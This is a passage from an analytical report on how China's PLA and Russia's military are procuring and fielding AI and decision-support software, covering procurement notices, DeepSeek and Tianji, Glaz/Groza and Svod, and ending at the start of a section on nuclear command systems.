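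The PLA has put a good deal of effort into simulation. It wants wargames that show a commander the likely results of each course of action, so that he can adjust the plan before giving an order. The Pentagon believes that the PLA is "almost certainly" adding AI to these games. The PLA has also set up professional "blue forces" that copy American equipment, organisation and tactics, which gives its units a more realistic opponent. But a simulated American admiral only does what the designers think a real one would do. If they are wrong, the AI can learn a plan that works in the simulation but would fail in a war.

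Chinese analysts are studying the war in Ukraine for useful ways to use AI and drones, and one PLA unit asked for software to translate Ukrainian texts, documents and images quickly. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted an increase in PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI in the spring of 2026. Studying foreign wars can help the PLA decide which tools it wants, but it does not give the PLA the data inside Maven.

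### What the PLA asked companies to build

The best evidence of what the PLA wants is the collection of more than 9,000 procurement notices that Probasco and colleagues assembled. They started with a larger set of documents, mostly procurement announcements, statements of intent to buy, requests for quotations and open tenders. They used keyword searches and an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to identify those related to AI. The model also translated the notices into English and extracted the main details.

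The researchers checked a subset of the model's translations and extracted details by hand. They then read a large subset of the notices to find those about command, communications, sensing, cyber operations and targeting. They consulted the Chinese text during the analysis. They largely left robots, autonomous vehicles, satellites and training for later papers.

The researchers counted a notice as AI-related if the purchase "may involve" AI. They included suitable hardware and the collection or labelling of data, but excluded medical systems. The 9,000 notices therefore cover more than AI systems, and only some concern decision support. The researchers did not count notices by task because many were vague and others covered several tasks, so when they write that the PLA made "many" requests of some kind, they are giving an impression from their reading.

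#### Forecasting world events

Some of the most ambitious requests were for strategic forecasting. The PLA wanted software that would collect news, social media posts and business data, plot events on a map, and predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. In one notice, it requested a system that would sort events by time, place and circumstances and predict how they would develop. At least one other requested system was meant to help operational commanders plan a response to major events at home or abroad.

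Current software can easily collect and map news, but predicting what people will do is much harder, as the launcher example showed. A thousand angry posts in Taipei might come before a riot, or they might come from a few hundred automated accounts. A foreign government that knew the PLA was reading such posts could also plant them.

#### Matching intelligence to targets

The PLA also requested a system to automatically match intelligence from several sources by target location, which is the data-fusion step in the launcher example. It asked for a "collaborative tactical cloud" as well, to connect reconnaissance with supporting fire, with reliable communications and little delay.

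Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, the first three steps of the kill chain. The PLA sought software to recognise objects in satellite radar and video, detect camouflaged soldiers, and follow a target filmed from several angles. A few notices covered damage assessment, such as measuring harm to buildings in panoramic drone images.

The requests correspond to a weakness that Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to have in dynamic targeting, which means quickly identifying, attacking and assessing targets that were not in the plan. Better recognition software would help a Chinese staff spot a truck that has just left a shed, but the staff would still need a commander with the authority and confidence to act on the sighting.

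#### Controlling more than 80 aircraft

In one notice the PLA asked for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues say that such command systems can coordinate surveillance and missile attacks and pass data quickly from sensors to weapons.

One person cannot steer 80 aircraft by hand, but might tell the system to search an area and leave the software to divide it up, choose routes and send replacements for lost aircraft. The published description does not make clear whether the PLA intended decision support or an autonomous weapon. Either would suit a military that prefers central control, because one headquarters could direct aircraft that would otherwise need many separate commanders.

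#### Finding American ships and submarines

A notable number of the PLA's requests concerned the sea, where it would have to find American ships and submarines in a war over Taiwan. Ships are hard to track partly because they move. An hour after a satellite photographs a ship travelling at 30 knots, the ship could be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of where it was photographed, an area of about 2,800 square nautical miles. The PLA asked for software to combine reports from different sensors, which would narrow the area and keep track of the ship between photographs. It also wanted models of normal shipping traffic to help it spot vessels behaving oddly.

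Submarines are harder to find, and American ones tend to be quieter than Chinese ones. Sonar operators listen for them, but differences in temperature and salinity bend sound as it travels through water, so a navy needs a good model of the ocean to interpret what it hears. The PLA requested data on background noise, salinity and temperature at depth. It also requested AI to strengthen weak sonar signals and recognise a submarine from its sound, and three-dimensional images of small underwater objects.

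These requests show how much the PLA worries about American submarines, but they don't show that it can find them. In 2026, Jones and colleagues still called submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy. Ocean data also have civilian uses, such as fishing and weather forecasting, and the researchers assumed a military purpose because the PLA was the buyer.

### How much a procurement notice proves

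A notice shows that someone in the PLA wanted a product and had some money for it, but exactly what they wanted can be unclear. The space notices were short and often didn't specify whether an "algorithm" for tracking satellites involved AI or only ordinary orbital mathematics. The Chinese term for "target detection" can mean choosing something to attack or just spotting an object in an image. Probasco and colleagues generally included such cases, so their collection probably overstates the PLA's interest in AI targeting somewhat.

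The small budgets suggest that the PLA did not expect every idea to work, and the short deadlines limited what companies could deliver. In three to six months, a company could adapt an existing image classifier, but it could hardly build, secure and test a command network for a whole theatre. Many of the notices also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which kept out some of the newest AI companies.

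The collection may also miss the most important systems. The researchers found no requests for major weapons in it. A classified contract for a state-owned defence company to build a theatre headquarters' main command software would not appear either. The notices may include prototypes that failed and omit secret systems that worked, so they could exaggerate or understate China's progress.

For most of the Chinese tools, only the original request is public, whereas Maven has had contract awards, repeat orders and training courses for ordinary operators. A contract award shows that a company agreed to build the tool, and a repeat order suggests that the buyer was satisfied. A training course is better evidence than either, because militaries do not usually train large numbers of people on an experiment.

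### DeepSeek and other language models

The PLA has awarded some contracts for tools based on language models. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose language models became popular in 2025, partly because anyone can download and adapt them. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months in which the PLA explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the total, since the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts for these tools.

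One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company eligible for classified work. Its military contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi, are for AI hardware built mainly around Huawei processors. They show that the PLA is buying computers to run AI, but those computers could run either a document search or a targeting program.

Downloadable models suit the PLA because a unit with its own copy of a DeepSeek model can change it and keep it on a closed network, and the developer cannot switch it off. A dispute with the developer, like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, would therefore matter less. PLA writers also value independence from American suppliers.

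#### Office work and command

Militaries can use LLMs for many tasks unrelated to command, so using one doesn't show that generals plan battles with it. A military hospital might use an LLM to suggest treatments, and a personnel office might use one to write letters. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped to develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for aeronautical research.

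Chinese police forces are trying out DeepSeek to combine case records, write incident reports and advise officers on the street. Cheung and Lau found that most of this work was at the pilot stage and that the police used the model mainly to draft documents and do other basic tasks. A PLA headquarters may well start with similar tasks, because drafting is easier to automate than planning and mistakes in it do less harm.

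The uses of DeepSeek in command are mostly proposals. PLA experts imagine connecting it to the whole chain of sensors, communications and headquarters. Researchers at the military's National University of Defence Technology suggest using it in electronic warfare to combine radar, satellite and drone data and advise commanders on how to counter enemy signals. Pilot projects for some military applications are already under way, but Cheung and Lau describe adoption overall as "nascent".

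A laboratory at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force outside the PLA proper, has built a planning assistant called Aiwu LLM+ (Defense One, 2025). It combines an LLM with the analysis of several kinds of data and a virtual assistant, and is meant to help plan tasks inside command information systems. It counts as a prototype because it is a working system in a university laboratory.

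#### Technical claims and military doubts

Some Chinese claims about DeepSeek's efficiency do not show that it is suited to use near the front. A paper from the National University of Defence Technology claims that DeepSeek's design can reduce the energy needed for training by about 40 percent compared with models of the GPT-4 class. Supporters present such savings as essential for running AI near the front, where jamming may cut the link to a data centre. But training happens before the model reaches the front, and whether it can run in a commander's vehicle depends on how much power and memory the finished model uses. Another paper puts DeepSeek at about one-eighth the size of GPT-4, a figure that is hard to check because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size.

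Other PLA authors are more cautious. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy thought that R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, was too large for small autonomous platforms. They considered V3, another DeepSeek model, more suitable, but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes produced unstable or high-risk tactical advice, including overly aggressive target assignments. The size comparison is puzzling because DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the full versions are equally large. The experts may have had smaller versions in mind.

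Defence research institutes also reported that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that some tests used too few cases to support firm conclusions. If a model produces different plans from the same reports a few minutes apart, headquarters staff have to find out whether the situation has changed or only the model's answer.

Critics also worry about data leaks, tampering and reasoning that nobody can inspect. Supporters have proposed checks by several parties, watermarks to trace the model's output, and stronger login controls. These measures would make it harder for an enemy to interfere, but would do little to prevent a genuine model from giving a properly identified officer an overly aggressive target assignment.

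PLA researchers have evidently tested these models closely enough to find specific faults, and they have published them. The institutions that support DeepSeek also say that military testing must first confirm its claimed advantages, which suggests that it had not done so by late 2025.

### Tianji, a military model with named uses

The strongest claims of operational use concern Tianji, an LLM that the Xiamen company DataExa launched for military customers in 2023. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, from the newsletter China: Technosphere, collects the company's descriptions. DataExa says Tianji answers military questions, compiles intelligence, plans missions, allocates forces and optimises operations. It also says the model comes in several sizes, up to 130 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and can work with DeepSeek.

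According to this account, a theatre command uses Tianji to plan the transport of ammunition, and a defence academy uses it to plan attacks on targets that may soon disappear. At a command academy, users can ask it how a certain tank performs at high altitude. A joint operations command centre has supposedly used Tianji to speed up the steps from threat assessment to damage assessment.

These jobs carry very different risks. One of DataExa's sample questions is which radars the aircraft carrier George Washington carries, and an officer can look that up. Ammunition transport is a well-understood problem with known roads, loads and distances. Planning an attack on a fleeting target requires judgements about the enemy and who is nearby, and leaves little time to check the answer.

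The hardware claim is plausible. The largest model appears to need six Huawei Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, or 384 gigabytes in all. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes, which leaves 124 gigabytes for the data the model handles while running. A headquarters could keep the equipment in a single cabinet.

The claims of use are harder to accept because they come from the seller and name no unit. DataExa lists sixteen military organisations as customers, including the navy, the air force and the Joint Staff Department. The list also includes the Strategic Support Force, which China dissolved in April 2024, so at least part of it is old. DataExa sells other software too, so a customer on the list may not have bought Tianji. One procurement document shows DataExa supplying a training platform based on a large model to a customer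 in Changsha, possibly the National University of Defence Technology. The document does not show that a theatre command relies on the model.

In March 2026 DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of an autonomous AI agent. Its release shows that Chinese suppliers, like American ones, are moving from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks. No military organisation has publicly said that it uses MilClaw.

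### Chips and borrowed models

Chinese military AI depends more on the United States than its supporters suggest. In some of its notices, the PLA has requested chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* summarises a 2026 report in which a congressional commission found that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that Chinese manufacturers lagged behind. Chinese companies had also used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

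The chip shortage probably affects training more than daily use, because training a leading model takes a large number of advanced chips, while a headquarters can run a finished one on a few. If DataExa's figures are right, export controls that slow the training of new Chinese models would not stop a theatre command from using an existing model on Huawei hardware. A headquarters would also have good reason not to send secret plans to a data centre in Malaysia.

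Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters in July that some Chinese researchers had also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence purposes. One way to do this is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Two congressional committee chairmen alleged in November that commercial Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect such answers, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Distillation saves time and computing power, but the new model may pick up the old one's mistakes. It also cannot supply knowledge the American model lacks, such as the PLA's own procedures.

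The Pentagon judged that Chinese LLMs moved closer to the leading American ones in 2024 and could help military decision-making by answering questions, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). It described this progress as an opportunity for the PLA to bring private-sector advances into its systems. A good commercial model is useful, but staffs also need access to the right data and a way to test the answers.

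### What has reached Chinese headquarters

The clearest official American claim that China is fielding AI decision-support systems concerns satellites. As of January 2024 China had more than 359 satellites for intelligence and surveillance, over three times as many as in 2018. According to the Department of Defense, the PLA is "investing in and fielding" new technologies that include automated detection and tracking from satellites in low orbit. The department does not specify which of these technologies are already in service, but its wording suggests that some software for finding targets is past the stage of laboratory research.

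The exercises provide more evidence about command than about AI. In May and October 2024, the Eastern Theatre Command's joint operations centre led two large exercises around Taiwan, Joint Sword 2024A and 2024B. The Pentagon reported better command and control, including closer coordination with the coast guard, but did not mention any AI tool in its account of the exercises. In January 2026, the PLA's newspaper reported that joint training across regions and units was becoming routine in the Southern Theatre Command. Tang (2026), in *The PLA’s Joint Operations Training Reform Remains in an Exploratory Phase*, judged that the PLA was still working out how to carry out the reform. Units still learning to operate together will have trouble agreeing on the common data and procedures that decision-support software needs.

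News reports sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. CW Pakistan, a technology site, described a Chinese AI command system as a "deployment", but in the same article it described AI agents that manage several units as a future development. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter from an American research institute, concludes that outsiders lack the reliable information they need to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI. It adds that PLA researchers themselves see AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant development.

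The grades below follow the same scale as for the American tools.

| Tool | Purpose | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Event-forecasting software | Predicting unrest and political tension from open sources | Requested |
| Intelligence-matching system | Linking reports to the location of a target | Requested |
| Multi-aircraft control system | Directing more than 80 aircraft at once | Requested |
| Ship and submarine detection software | Finding and tracking vessels from sensor data | Requested |
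| AI for wargames | Comparing courses of action | In development, by the Pentagon's estimate |
| Aiwu LLM+ | Task planning for command systems | Prototyped |
| DeepSeek-based tools | Analysis, drafting and proposed command uses | Some on trial |
| Tianji | Questions, logistics and mission planning | Prototyped; its seller claims use by a theatre command |
| Automated satellite detection | Finding and tracking objects from orbit | Possibly fielded, by the Pentagon's account |

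There is no public record of any of these tools being used in combat. A low grade may also reflect secrecy, particularly for the satellite software. The Pentagon's December 2025 report mostly describes 2024, so it contains little about what Chinese units received in the following two years.

### The command system the tools would join

Any decision-support software the PLA fields will have to work within its command structure. Chinese units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party. Party leaders consider this arrangement a strength because it secures their control. Jones and colleagues think it could cause disagreement and confusion in combat and limit initiative and quick responses. Software might produce a plan in seconds, but the decision would take longer if the commander and commissar disagreed about it. But a recommendation they both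 see might help them agree, or let both avoid responsibility by accepting it.

Corruption can make the PLA's data unreliable. Jones and colleagues warn of falsified training certificates, logistics and maintenance records, and evaluation reports. Decision-support software would treat those records as accurate. If a brigade reports forty working missile launchers when it has twenty-five, a planning tool will assign tasks to fifteen launchers that cannot fire. An experienced officer who knows the brigade might doubt the number, but PLA leaders want the software partly because they have too few officers whose judgement they trust.

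The United States could make these weaknesses worse in a war. Jones and colleagues recommend attacking PLA networks with cyber operations, electronic warfare and long-range weapons to create uncertainty and set commanders and commissars against each other. A commander who depended on software would then have to decide without it, or with data the enemy might have altered.

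## What has Russia put into service?

Russian troops use decision-support software in combat every day. Most of it does narrow jobs, such as turning a drone's view of a trench into aiming instructions for a mortar. The defence ministry has also worked for about twenty years on a single automated command system for all its forces, but has not finished it.

The most detailed public account is CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 study by Kateryna Bondar. It draws on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups where engineers and volunteers discuss the software they build for the war. These sources contain much more about what developers are working on and what goes wrong than about how many units use each tool.

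### One command system for all forces

Soviet engineers began work on automated command systems in the 1950s, alongside the missile programme, as Luzin recounts in *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*. Versions for aircraft, ships and ground forces followed, but there were too few of them, and the army did not rely on them in its campaigns for two decades after the Soviet collapse.

The current project dates from the early 2000s and resembles CJADC2. It would connect sensors, headquarters and weapons in one digital environment, from tactical units up to the national leadership. Software would display the situation, pass on orders and target data, and record events. The aim is to shorten the delays between detecting a target, assessing it, giving an order and firing.

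The ministry started with standards for terminology, system design and communications. In 2013 it adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, as the common platform for its command systems. The ministry had access to Astra Linux's source code, which it did not have with Windows. Common standards make it easier to combine data, but they did not produce a working system. CSIS found no complete system at the tactical level, where units still depended on commercial software and tools that volunteers had written.

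Russian military writers also want to add an AI component to the system. It would forecast how far and how fast a force would advance and what losses it would take. These forecasts would depend on the enemy's choices, as in the launcher example. The component would also develop courses of action for both sides, but the commander would still choose which to follow. There is little public evidence that any Russian headquarters has such a component.

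### Why it stalled

CSIS attributes the failure more to organisation than to technology. The ministry gave the work to Soviet-era state research institutes, which are good at designing missiles and jamming equipment but lack the people and methods for modern software. Low pay was another problem. Before the 2022 invasion, according to Luzin, the ministry's main institute in this field advertised for a researcher in applied mathematics and command systems at 30,000 to 40,000 roubles a month, then about $400 to $540.

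The institutes also started work without knowing enough about their users. Developers of a command system need to know what each headquarters does, what information it needs and which systems it already has. In Russia they collected this through "informational surveys", which still relied heavily on paper questionnaires sent to a wide range of organisations. The answers were often late, incomplete or inconsistent. For example, if an artillery brigade counts its ammunition in rounds and a depot counts in crates, developers who ask only for "stocks" will not notice the difference until the finished program adds the two numbers together.

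Several organisations collected and owned the data, and it was unclear which was accountable for it. They duplicated one another's work and produced datasets that did not match. GAO also found duplication in the Pentagon, but Palantir already had a working product there that the commands could share.

The best-known failure was the Unified Tactical-Level Control System. It combined secure radios, vehicle computers and data links to give units a live picture of the battlefield. Russian forces reportedly used it in the Kavkaz exercise of 2016, and it was in production by 2018. Reports from the field later described unreliable links, uneven integration between units and poor resistance to jamming. A shared map is dangerous when its links fail, because it still shows the last reported positions and a commander may not realise they are old.

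Troops turned to civilian apps instead. They marked targets and artillery positions in AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, until early 2025, when a doctored version that copied users' locations, contacts and files circulated. They streamed drone video and coordinated attacks over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Russia banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it through virtual private networks because they had nothing comparable.

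Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister for digital development, said in November 2026 that the ministry used to leave the development of new software entirely to the defence industry but now wants to develop the most necessary programs itself, according to Kommersant's *Минобороны займется критичными для армии IT-разработками* (2026). The ministry's plan for this covers ten years.

### Glaz/Groza, from a click to an artillery round

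Russia's most successful tool, Glaz/Groza ("eye" and "thunderstorm"), began outside the official programme. It appeared in 2023 as an aid for correcting artillery and mortar fire, and nobody has publicly identified its developer. Pilot versions reached units in early 2024. By August 2025 drone crews, artillery batteries and the reconnaissance units that support them were using it routinely.

A drone operator runs Glaz on the drone's remote controller, often a commercial model from the Chinese company DJI. When he sees a target, he places a crosshair on it and clicks once. Glaz then calculates the target's coordinates from the data the drone sends about its position and movement.

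The calculation is mostly geometry. In a simplified example, a drone hovers 300 metres above flat ground with its camera pointing 45 degrees below the horizon. The target is then 300 metres ahead along the ground, and the software adds that distance to the drone's position in the direction the camera faces. A one-degree error in the camera angle would move the result by about 10 metres.

Glaz sends the coordinates to another team member's tablet, where Groza shows the target on a map. Groza uses stored firing tables for the gun or mortar to calculate the range, the direction and the angle of the barrel. A fire direction officer sends these figures to the crew, who fire.

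Next the operator moves the crosshair to where the round landed and clicks again. Groza compares the two points and calculates new settings for the gun. Comparing the points also reduces the effect of errors in the drone's data. If Glaz places both the target and the impact 10 metres too far north, the distance between them, which the crew needs to adjust its fire, is still correct.

CSIS reports that the software cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes by replacing manual map work and spoken reports, but it does not give an average or describe a set of timed missions. The interval also includes the shell's flight and the gun crew's work, so it does not measure how long an officer takes to decide. Still, a large time saving is plausible when software takes over map reading, dictation and arithmetic.

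Groza has since gained other functions. Russian drone crews compete for radio frequencies and often jam one another by accident. A newer module lets units reserve frequencies, plan routes that keep the drone in radio contact, and count the drones they have left. A companion program, ZOV Maps, replaces AlpineQuest.

### How much of it is AI?

The sequence above uses hardly any AI. A person finds and identifies the target. The software does trigonometry, looks up values in tables and transmits data, none of which requires learning from examples. Computer vision could be added to mark possible targets for the operator, but CSIS does not describe it as part of the standard workflow.

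RUSI's *Struggling, Not Crumbling*, a commentary from late 2023, points out that Russian sources often use "automation" and "machine learning" interchangeably. An official's claim of "automated" strikes is therefore not evidence of AI. The Glaz/Groza example suggests that an army with poor communications can gain much of the speed promised by AI from ordinary software. That makes it harder to credit AI with the whole improvement when a system such as Maven combines AI with ordinary software.

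### Svod

Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, a tactical situational-awareness system, in August 2025. It is unclear how much of it is new. CSIS thinks it could be a reworking of earlier projects, and *«Свод»*, an article on the Russian military site Topwar.ru, calls it a continuation of a failed tactical system.

Belousov said in December 2025 that Svod would bring officials from platoon level upwards into one secure information space, according to TASS's *Svod system data can be used to train military AIs*. They would see weather reports, maps, satellite images and data on the air and ground situation on approved devices. An officer could, for example, check whether engineers had reported mines on a road before sending a vehicle down it.

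In his November interview with Kommersant (Sotak 2026, *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»*), Shcherbinin described Svod as a set of connected digital services. Neighbouring units can use it to exchange target data directly. He stressed that it is not an automated command system and that ordinary soldiers, not only commanders, can use it. Commanders still make the decisions and issue combat orders, according to Life.ru's summary of the interview, *Систему «СВОД» внедрили во все группировки российских войск*.

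The ministry wrote on Telegram that Svod would use AI to analyse intelligence, model possible scenarios and help leaders make decisions, according to Trud's *Военен AI*, a Bulgarian version of a Forbes analysis. The NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration* describes a more limited role. It concludes from available reports that Svod mainly filters data and ranks targets. Even a simple ranking can influence a commander, as the launcher example showed.

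#### The trial with the "Center" grouping

Russia divides its forces in Ukraine into six groupings, each responsible for part of the front. The "Center" grouping tried Svod first, in the autumn of 2025. By December Belousov had declared the trial a success and set September 2026 as the deadline for introducing the system in all six, according to the Russian news site www1.ru.

In July 2026 Major General Konstantin Nechaev, who commands the "Center" grouping, told Belousov after ten months of using Svod that the system had made it possible to automate strikes on the enemy, and that every unit using it spoke of it only positively (News.ru, *Белоусову рассказали, как армия улучшила удары с помощью ИИ и спутников*). By his account, target coordinates go quickly to artillery crews and strike drone operators. Life.ru's *В Минобороны заявили об использовании ВСУ нейросетей против ресурсов ВС РФ*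 reports that the grouping has also set up teams that study the results of drone attacks and look for operators' mistakes.

Unanimous praise for software still on trial is hard to believe, especially when a general is reporting it to his minister. Shcherbinin's account is more credible. Each grouping has support centres that soldiers can contact by secure telephone, messaging app or chatbot when something does not work. The developer corrects the fault and sends all users an update. This is a much better way to learn what users need than the older project's paper questionnaires.

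#### Did Svod meet its deadline?

The rollout was due to begin in April 2026 with the 2nd and 41st armies, which were fighting near Pokrovsk. In late July, Vladimir Orlov, a Russian commentator who says he knows Svod well, told Ukraina.ru that it was still in combat trials and had not spread to the whole front. He said higher headquarters were exchanging information and sending targets to drones, but some tactical units lacked stable connections (*Автоматизированное уничтожение противника*, 2026).

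In November Shcherbinin said that Belousov's order had been fulfilled, but he said only that all six groupings had used Svod's services "in one volume or another" in September. He also said that the ministry still had to add users, extend the system to more levels of command and train instructors. RIA Novosti, the state news agency, wrote in its headline only that the military had "tested" Svod in the war zone (*В зоне СВО испытали цифровую систему взаимодействия и осведомленности*, 2026).

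Russia therefore met the deadline only in the sense that some part of every grouping had used some part of Svod. Because Svod is a collection of services, a headquarters that opened only Svod's maps could count as a user. Khomyakov (2026), in *Russia’s Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption*, reports user numbers for two of the ministry's office AI tools but none for Svod, so we cannot tell whether most platoons have Svod or only a few headquarters do.

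The grades used for American and Chinese tools are also harder to apply to Svod, because Russia tests its software in combat. A tool can receive the highest grade, "used in combat", while most units are still waiting for it.

Poor connections may limit Svod as they limited its predecessor. NATO C2COE warns that jamming, cyber attacks or overloaded links could quickly remove its advantages, particularly if it depends on central servers or commercial satellites. It adds that Russian forces have been good at switching to backup communications, so a brief disruption would not disable the system. Russian sceptics cited by Topwar.ru object that every unshielded device on the network can reveal its position to enemy electronic-warfare units.

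### What Russian specialists consider ready

Russian military authors have rated their own AI on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in real operations). According to CSIS, they put image and sensor analysis at levels 6 to 9 and text analysis at 1 to 3. Software for recognising targets is therefore either in use or has worked as a prototype in realistic conditions, while software for understanding military documents is still experimental. The ratings do not measure how often the software misidentifies targets.

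The difference makes sense, because drones produce vast amounts of video and it is soon clear after an attack whether the software guided them to the right place. Russia also has a common set of tools for this work, Platform-GNS, from an aviation research centre. It lets engineers prepare images, train a recognition model and test it, partly without writing code. Defence companies, ministry organisations and universities receive it free. A specialised version, Avtomat, recognises ground targets from the air and can run on Russian processors.

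Some more ambitious systems are in combat trials, according to Shcherbinin. He said that the ministry was introducing AI that combines information from sensors, satellites and open sources into a constantly updated model of the situation, and he compared such systems with the products of Palantir and Anduril. Kommersant's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* reports that they can recommend targets and suggest which weapon to use, based on its speed, range, accuracy and cost. These are the closest Russian equivalent to Maven described in official statements, but Shcherbinin did not say which functions were on trial or how well they worked.

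Text analysis has also advanced since Russian authors rated it. CSIS wrote in early 2026 that Russia had no certified military tool of this kind in operational use. By November, according to Khomyakov, more than 2,000 people in over 35 central military bodies had access to an LLM that answers questions and makes recommendations. A separate platform for AI agents had over 1,400 users. Both can handle restricted documents, and the available agents draft regulations and make presentations. They could reduce the paperwork that takes up more than half of commanders' planning time, but no one has shown that they help anyone plan an attack.

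### Foreign models

Russia depends on foreign AI for much of this work. CSIS finds that Russian developers adapt open-weight (downloadable) models, including France's Mistral, China's Qwen and America's LLaMA. They also use YOLO, a widely available family of models for finding objects in images. The Russian military can keep its own copies of these models, as the PLA can with DeepSeek, so sanctions cannot easily cut off its access.

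There is less evidence that the military uses the language models than that it uses YOLO and similar tools. Much of it comes from job advertisements, which show that Russian civilian companies build systems on these LLMs. CSIS infers that the military will probably draw on the same software and engineers. It found no public evidence of formal partnerships between the ministry and Russia's large technology companies, although their models, such as GigaChat and YandexGPT, would be obvious candidates. Khomyakov does not say which model the ministry's new reference system uses.

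### Catching up with Ukraine

Drones carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions, according to a senior officer in Russia's drone forces. But Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that the Defense Ministry had no complete system for managing drones. They estimated that Russia was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine, which already had Delta, a battlefield system with built-in drone control. Existing Russian prototypes mostly used drones as remote cameras or did a single narrow job.

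Groupings have tried to fill the gap themselves. In July 2025 the ministry said that one had developed a drone-management system that reduced its losses, according to www1.ru (2025). That September the ministry convened a technical council to work towards a common system. The scholars' estimate is now nearly two years old, and Ukraine has made progress since then. By December 2025 Delta had over 200,000 users, according to ArmyInform's *Ministry of Defence presented a detailed status of defence digital transformation* (2025). Ukrainian officials also say that Delta has cut the time from detection to strike from hours or days to minutes, almost the same claim as the one made for Glaz/Groza.

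Russia's strength is spreading a tool once it works. Artillery cadets learn Glaz/Groza at the Mikhailovskaya academy, and a volunteer-run drone school called Arkhangel teaches it in a 10-day programme. These courses suggest that Glaz/Groza is in regular use, as similar courses do for Maven.

In mid-2025 Belousov also ordered a single database of the losses that drones inflict on the enemy. It combines drone video, telemetry and strike results, and links each recording to the operator's personal number. Instructors can use it to see whether a pilot is improving, and developers can use the labelled video to train AI. Russia now collects examples every day of what damaged tanks and camouflaged guns look like from above, and a recognition model needs thousands of them.

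| Tool | Purpose | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Automated command system | Linking all sensors, headquarters and weapons | Unfinished; no complete version at the tactical level |
| Glaz/Groza | Turning drone observations into artillery fire | Fielded and used in combat, with little AI |
| Svod | Shared map, intelligence and target data | Used in combat; extent of fielding unknown |
| Common drone-management system | Directing drones of all types | In development |
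| Target and weapon recommendation | Combining intelligence and proposing strikes | Partly on trial in combat |
| LLM reference system and AI agents | Answering questions and drafting documents | In use in central offices |

### False reports on a shared map

False reports would mislead Russian software, as falsified records would mislead the PLA's, and Russian officers sometimes have reasons to exaggerate. A genuine video of a strike can show a decoy or a vehicle that another crew had already destroyed, so CSIS overstates the protection when it says that the personal numbers in the drone database prevent operators from falsifying their results. Claims about territory are even harder to check, because no single video can show who controls a village.

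Suppose a company has orders to capture a village by Friday. On Friday it holds only three houses at the edge, but its commander reports that he has taken the whole village. The map then marks the village as Russian. An artillery officer removes it from his target list to avoid hitting his own side, a supply truck takes the road through it, and the neighbouring battalion advances, believing its flank is safe. False reports caused such mistakes long before computers, but on a shared map the error reaches every headquarters at once.

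Repetition can make the error look like confirmation. Suppose the software starts with even odds that the village has fallen, and a report that it has fallen is three times as likely if this is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 75 percent. The battalion and the regiment then pass the same claim upwards. If the software treats the three messages as independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96 percent, although the two later messages add no new evidence.

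A drone might then film armed men in the village. Software that relies on the map could label them as Russian, so footage that should cast doubt on the report would appear to confirm it. To avoid this, the system would have to record who made each claim and whether any sensor had confirmed it, and mark the village as disputed when sensor data contradict a claim. Public descriptions of Svod do not make clear whether it does this.

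These exaggerated records could also distort later plans. An AI trained on them would learn that one company can capture a village of that size in a few days, and it would recommend the same force for the next village. The next commander would then face an unrealistic deadline and the same temptation to exaggerate.

Russia's command culture makes such errors harder to correct. According to the analysis in Trud, front-line officers are expected to follow orders even when their superiors misunderstand the situation on the ground. Luzin describes distrust within the hierarchy and a habit of passing decisions upwards. In 2020 the national command centre in Moscow directly managed the movement of Russian peacekeepers from their base to an airfield. Luzin also warns that officers may follow a computer's recommendations mechanically to avoid responsibility. With a detailed live map, generals could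 interfere even more, acting on information that the officers below them know is wrong.

The same network could also expose false reports if a lieutenant's drone video reached the general without passing through the officers in between. Those officers would then have a reason to keep the video off the network.

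## What is being added to nuclear warning and command systems?

American commanders have said openly that they want AI in NC3, the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry nuclear orders. The public evidence so far is mostly statements of intent, requests to industry and software in development. China has built many new warning sensors but has published almost nothing about the software that connects them to its leaders. Russia's best-known automated nuclear system, Perimeter, dates from the 1980s.

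### From launch to decision

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. The table gives a timeline for the longer flight from the American side. The procedures are secret, so the figures are rounded estimates based on accounts by former officers and officials. Some stages can overlap.

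| Minutes after launch | What happens | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
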